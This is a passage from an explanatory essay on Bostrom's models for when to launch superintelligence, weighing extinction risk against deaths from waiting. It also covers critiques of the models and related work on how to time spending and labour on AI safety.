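Bostrom asks the same question from a person-affecting perspective, meaning he considers only the interests of people who already exist. He also sets aside unusual topics such as the moral status of digital minds. From this perspective, the danger of waiting is that people die in the ordinary way, as about 170,000 do every day. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

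He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, or a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Superintelligence could cure ageing and leave everyone with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy when the risk that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

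With the option to wait, his formula for the risk at which to launch is almost the same as Binder's:

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after it. At 10% safety progress a year, P is 18.6%. At that point, another year of safety work would reduce the launch risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of the people who would have benefited would die while waiting.

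The next table applies the two formulas to several background hazards, with the launch risk falling by 10% a year. The first row is Bostrom's case.

| Yearly hazard | Average time until it strikes | Launch when the risk falls to | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if the risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (a person's death) | 40 years | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 1% (extinction) | 100 years | 8.7% | 8 years | 17 years |
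| 0.1% (extinction) | 1,000 years | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| 0.01% (extinction) | 10,000 years | 0.1% | 51 years | 59 years |

The rows differ mainly in whose death counts as the loss from waiting. Someone who cares only about people alive now has a horizon of a few decades. Someone who cares about whether humanity has a future has a horizon of centuries or more, unless they think extinction from other causes is close. They disagree about ethics and the size of the background risk, and better estimates of AI safety progress wouldn't settle that.

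Under the same formula, the best time to launch depends on how long a person has left to live. Starting from a launch risk of 50%, someone with ten years left should want to launch after about four months, at a risk of 48%. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk is 13%. A shorter horizon favours taking the risk here because doing nothing means dying soon, whereas doing nothing in the campaign example had no such consequence.

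### What drives the answer

Faster safety progress can lengthen or shorten the best delay. The table below gives Bostrom's results before he adds discounting, along with the launch risk his formula implies.

| Fall in risk per year | Launch when the risk is | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
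| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The best delay is longest when progress is neither very slow nor fast. With very slow progress, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile unless the risk is extreme, and with fast progress a short wait is enough. One entry in the published table appears to be an error. It gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk and 1% progress, but the model's formula gives 31.

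Discounting matters as much as safety progress in some cases. If people value each later year 3% less than the one before, a 1,400-year life is worth only about 1.8 times as much as a 40-year life. If the choice is to launch now or never, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% without discounting to 44%. With a 50% initial risk and safety progress of 1% a year, the best plan changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years.

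His other adjustments have smaller effects. If life after the launch is twice as good, the best delays get shorter. If people value extra years less the longer they already expect to live, the delays get somewhat longer. With both adjustments, plus 3% discounting and 10% safety progress a year, a society that starts at an 80% risk should wait 12.5 years and launch when the risk has fallen to 21%.

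Bostrom then lets safety progress vary. He supposes that researchers learn much faster once they have a complete system to study than while they only have its predecessors. After AGI becomes available, the risk falls at 70% a year for 0.3 years, then 25% a year for one year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and then 2% a year. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it.

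The lengths of these pauses come largely from the assumed schedule. In 32 of the 44 cases in which some pause is best, the pause ends exactly when a period of faster progress ends, after 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years. The case for rushing towards AGI also depends on the schedule. In one scenario, AGI would normally arrive in 20 years, the risk is now 50%, and safety progress before AGI is 5% a year. Society should then speed up development and launch after 1.3 years, because the model assumes researchers can learn more in a few months with the real system than in many years without it. The argument for speed is much weaker if that jump in learning is smaller than assumed, or if nobody can enforce the pause afterwards.

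### Learning from safety tests

In most of these calculations, waiting reduces the risk but provides no information about it. Only one of Bostrom's models includes learning. In that model, the decision-maker doesn't know the initial risk and considers seven values from 1% to 99% equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then a rule that sets the launch time based on the test results, earlier after repeated passes and later after failures.

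| Scenario | Average launch, no tests | Average launch, tests | Risk at launch, no tests | Risk at launch, tests | Gain in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI available now, slower later progress | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.6% |
| AGI available now, faster later progress | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 3.0% |
| AGI in 20 years, faster progress | 0.3 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

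These launch times are measured from the moment AGI becomes available. Testing sometimes leads to an earlier launch at a slightly higher average risk, because the decision-maker no longer has to delay safe systems as a precaution against dangerous ones. As in other stopping problems, information is valuable both when it justifies stopping sooner and when it justifies continuing.

The gains are small because each test provides little information. A system with a 10% risk passes a test 90% of the time, and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. If the two risk levels were equally likely beforehand, one pass raises the probability of the lower one only from 50% to 53%. Bostrom acknowledges that infrequent and insensitive tests explain much of the result, and that real tests could also help researchers decide what to fix. The benefit also depends on whether companies and governments would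 delay a launch after a failure.

### Replies to Bostrom

Online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* focuses on the paper's ethical assumption. One critic argues that the conclusion follows without any calculation if humanity should gamble almost anything on immortality for the present generation and only AI can provide it. The critic also objects that the paper often states its conclusions without repeating the condition they depend on.

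Bostrom replies that the paper's title makes clear that it considers only existing people. He adds that philosophers commonly work out a position's implications without endorsing it, and that his earlier papers did the same for the impersonal view, which counts all possible future people. He also thinks governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. The critic answers that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would consider human extinction a catastrophe even if everyone alive died happy. Neither side shows how much weight the public gives future people, though another commenter points to a survey in which people didn't rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

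Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, argues that the model also misrepresents people who exist now, because it counts their well-being but leaves out most of their preferences, including many people's wish for humanity to continue after their own deaths. He thinks few would accept even a 1% chance of universal death in exchange for a thousand-year life, and that a launch should at least require consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He has no survey to support the 1% figure, but the consent objection doesn't depend on it, because a plan that maximises average life expectancy can still impose a fatal risk on people who have refused it.

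Even limited concern for future generations can justify a much longer wait. Suppose the risk is now 50% and falls by 10% a year. Launching after 9.4 years then gives the highest life expectancy, about 910 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of future generations could wait 19.6 years, which would reduce the risk at launch from 18.6% to 6.3%.

Bostrom's measure also treats very different outcomes as equal. He notes that the risk could represent the expected share of the population that a launch kills. Under that interpretation, a launch certain to kill a random fifth of humanity counts the same as one with a 20% chance of killing everybody, although only the second could cause human extinction. The model's worst outcome is death, so it leaves out futures in which people survive under permanent oppression.

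Medical progress could affect the best delay as much as ethics. If treatments for ageing arrived without superintelligence, people would have less to lose by waiting for it. He suggests that a 90% fall in the rate of age-related decline within five years could justify a delay of 50 years. But he doesn't estimate how likely this is, so his main results give the best delay only if no such treatment is coming.

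He draws no policy recommendation from the models, partly because nobody can simply choose a launch date. He also describes how someone who cares much more about today than tomorrow could delay the launch forever by postponing it each time the date arrives. A rule that ties the launch to measured risk prevents this only if people follow it when the risk reaches the agreed level.

### When to spend money and labour on safety

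A funder or researcher has a related choice between working on AI safety now and saving resources for later. Toby Ord's 2014 essay on the timing of labour discusses this choice for work to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. People who work long before a danger arrives can't see clearly which problems will matter, so work on specific problems tends to be more useful later. Setting a field's direction, acquiring skills and recruiting people tend to be more useful early because their benefits have longer to build up.

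In his argument, the horizon is the time until the danger arrives, and waiting gives people a clearer view of the problem. When the deadline is near, there is less reason to delay work on specific problems and less time for investments in people to produce results.

In 2022, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer built a quantitative model of the same decision for funders. They concluded that funders should probably be spending more on AGI safety than they were at the time.

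A much simpler calculation shows why the deadline matters so much. Suppose a fund earns 5% a year, and what the funder learns makes each pound 10% more effective a year. There is also a chance λ each year that AGI arrives and makes the remaining money useless. Waiting one year multiplies the expected value of a pound by

1.05 × 1.10 × (1 − λ)

This is greater than 1 if λ is below 13.4%, meaning the expected wait for AGI is more than 7.5 years. If learning improves grants by only 2% a year, the funder should wait only if the expected wait for AGI is more than about 15 years. The funder's estimate of how fast grants are improving is therefore as important as the AI forecast, and harder to check.

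The calculation leaves out diminishing returns and the behaviour of other funders. The first million pounds in a year usually funds better projects than the tenth, so a funder should spread spending over time even when waiting looks better for the average pound. Saving is more attractive if other funders are about to spend a lot. Spending early is more attractive if a field will need experienced staff to absorb money later.

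Economists have built models that weigh AI's benefits against its dangers but don't include a period of study. As Bostrom describes it, Charles Jones's 2024 model has a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and the planner accepts much more total risk if AI also reduces death rates. A 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a reason to hurry, because faster growth could shorten the period in which humanity can build weapons that threaten its survival but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety.
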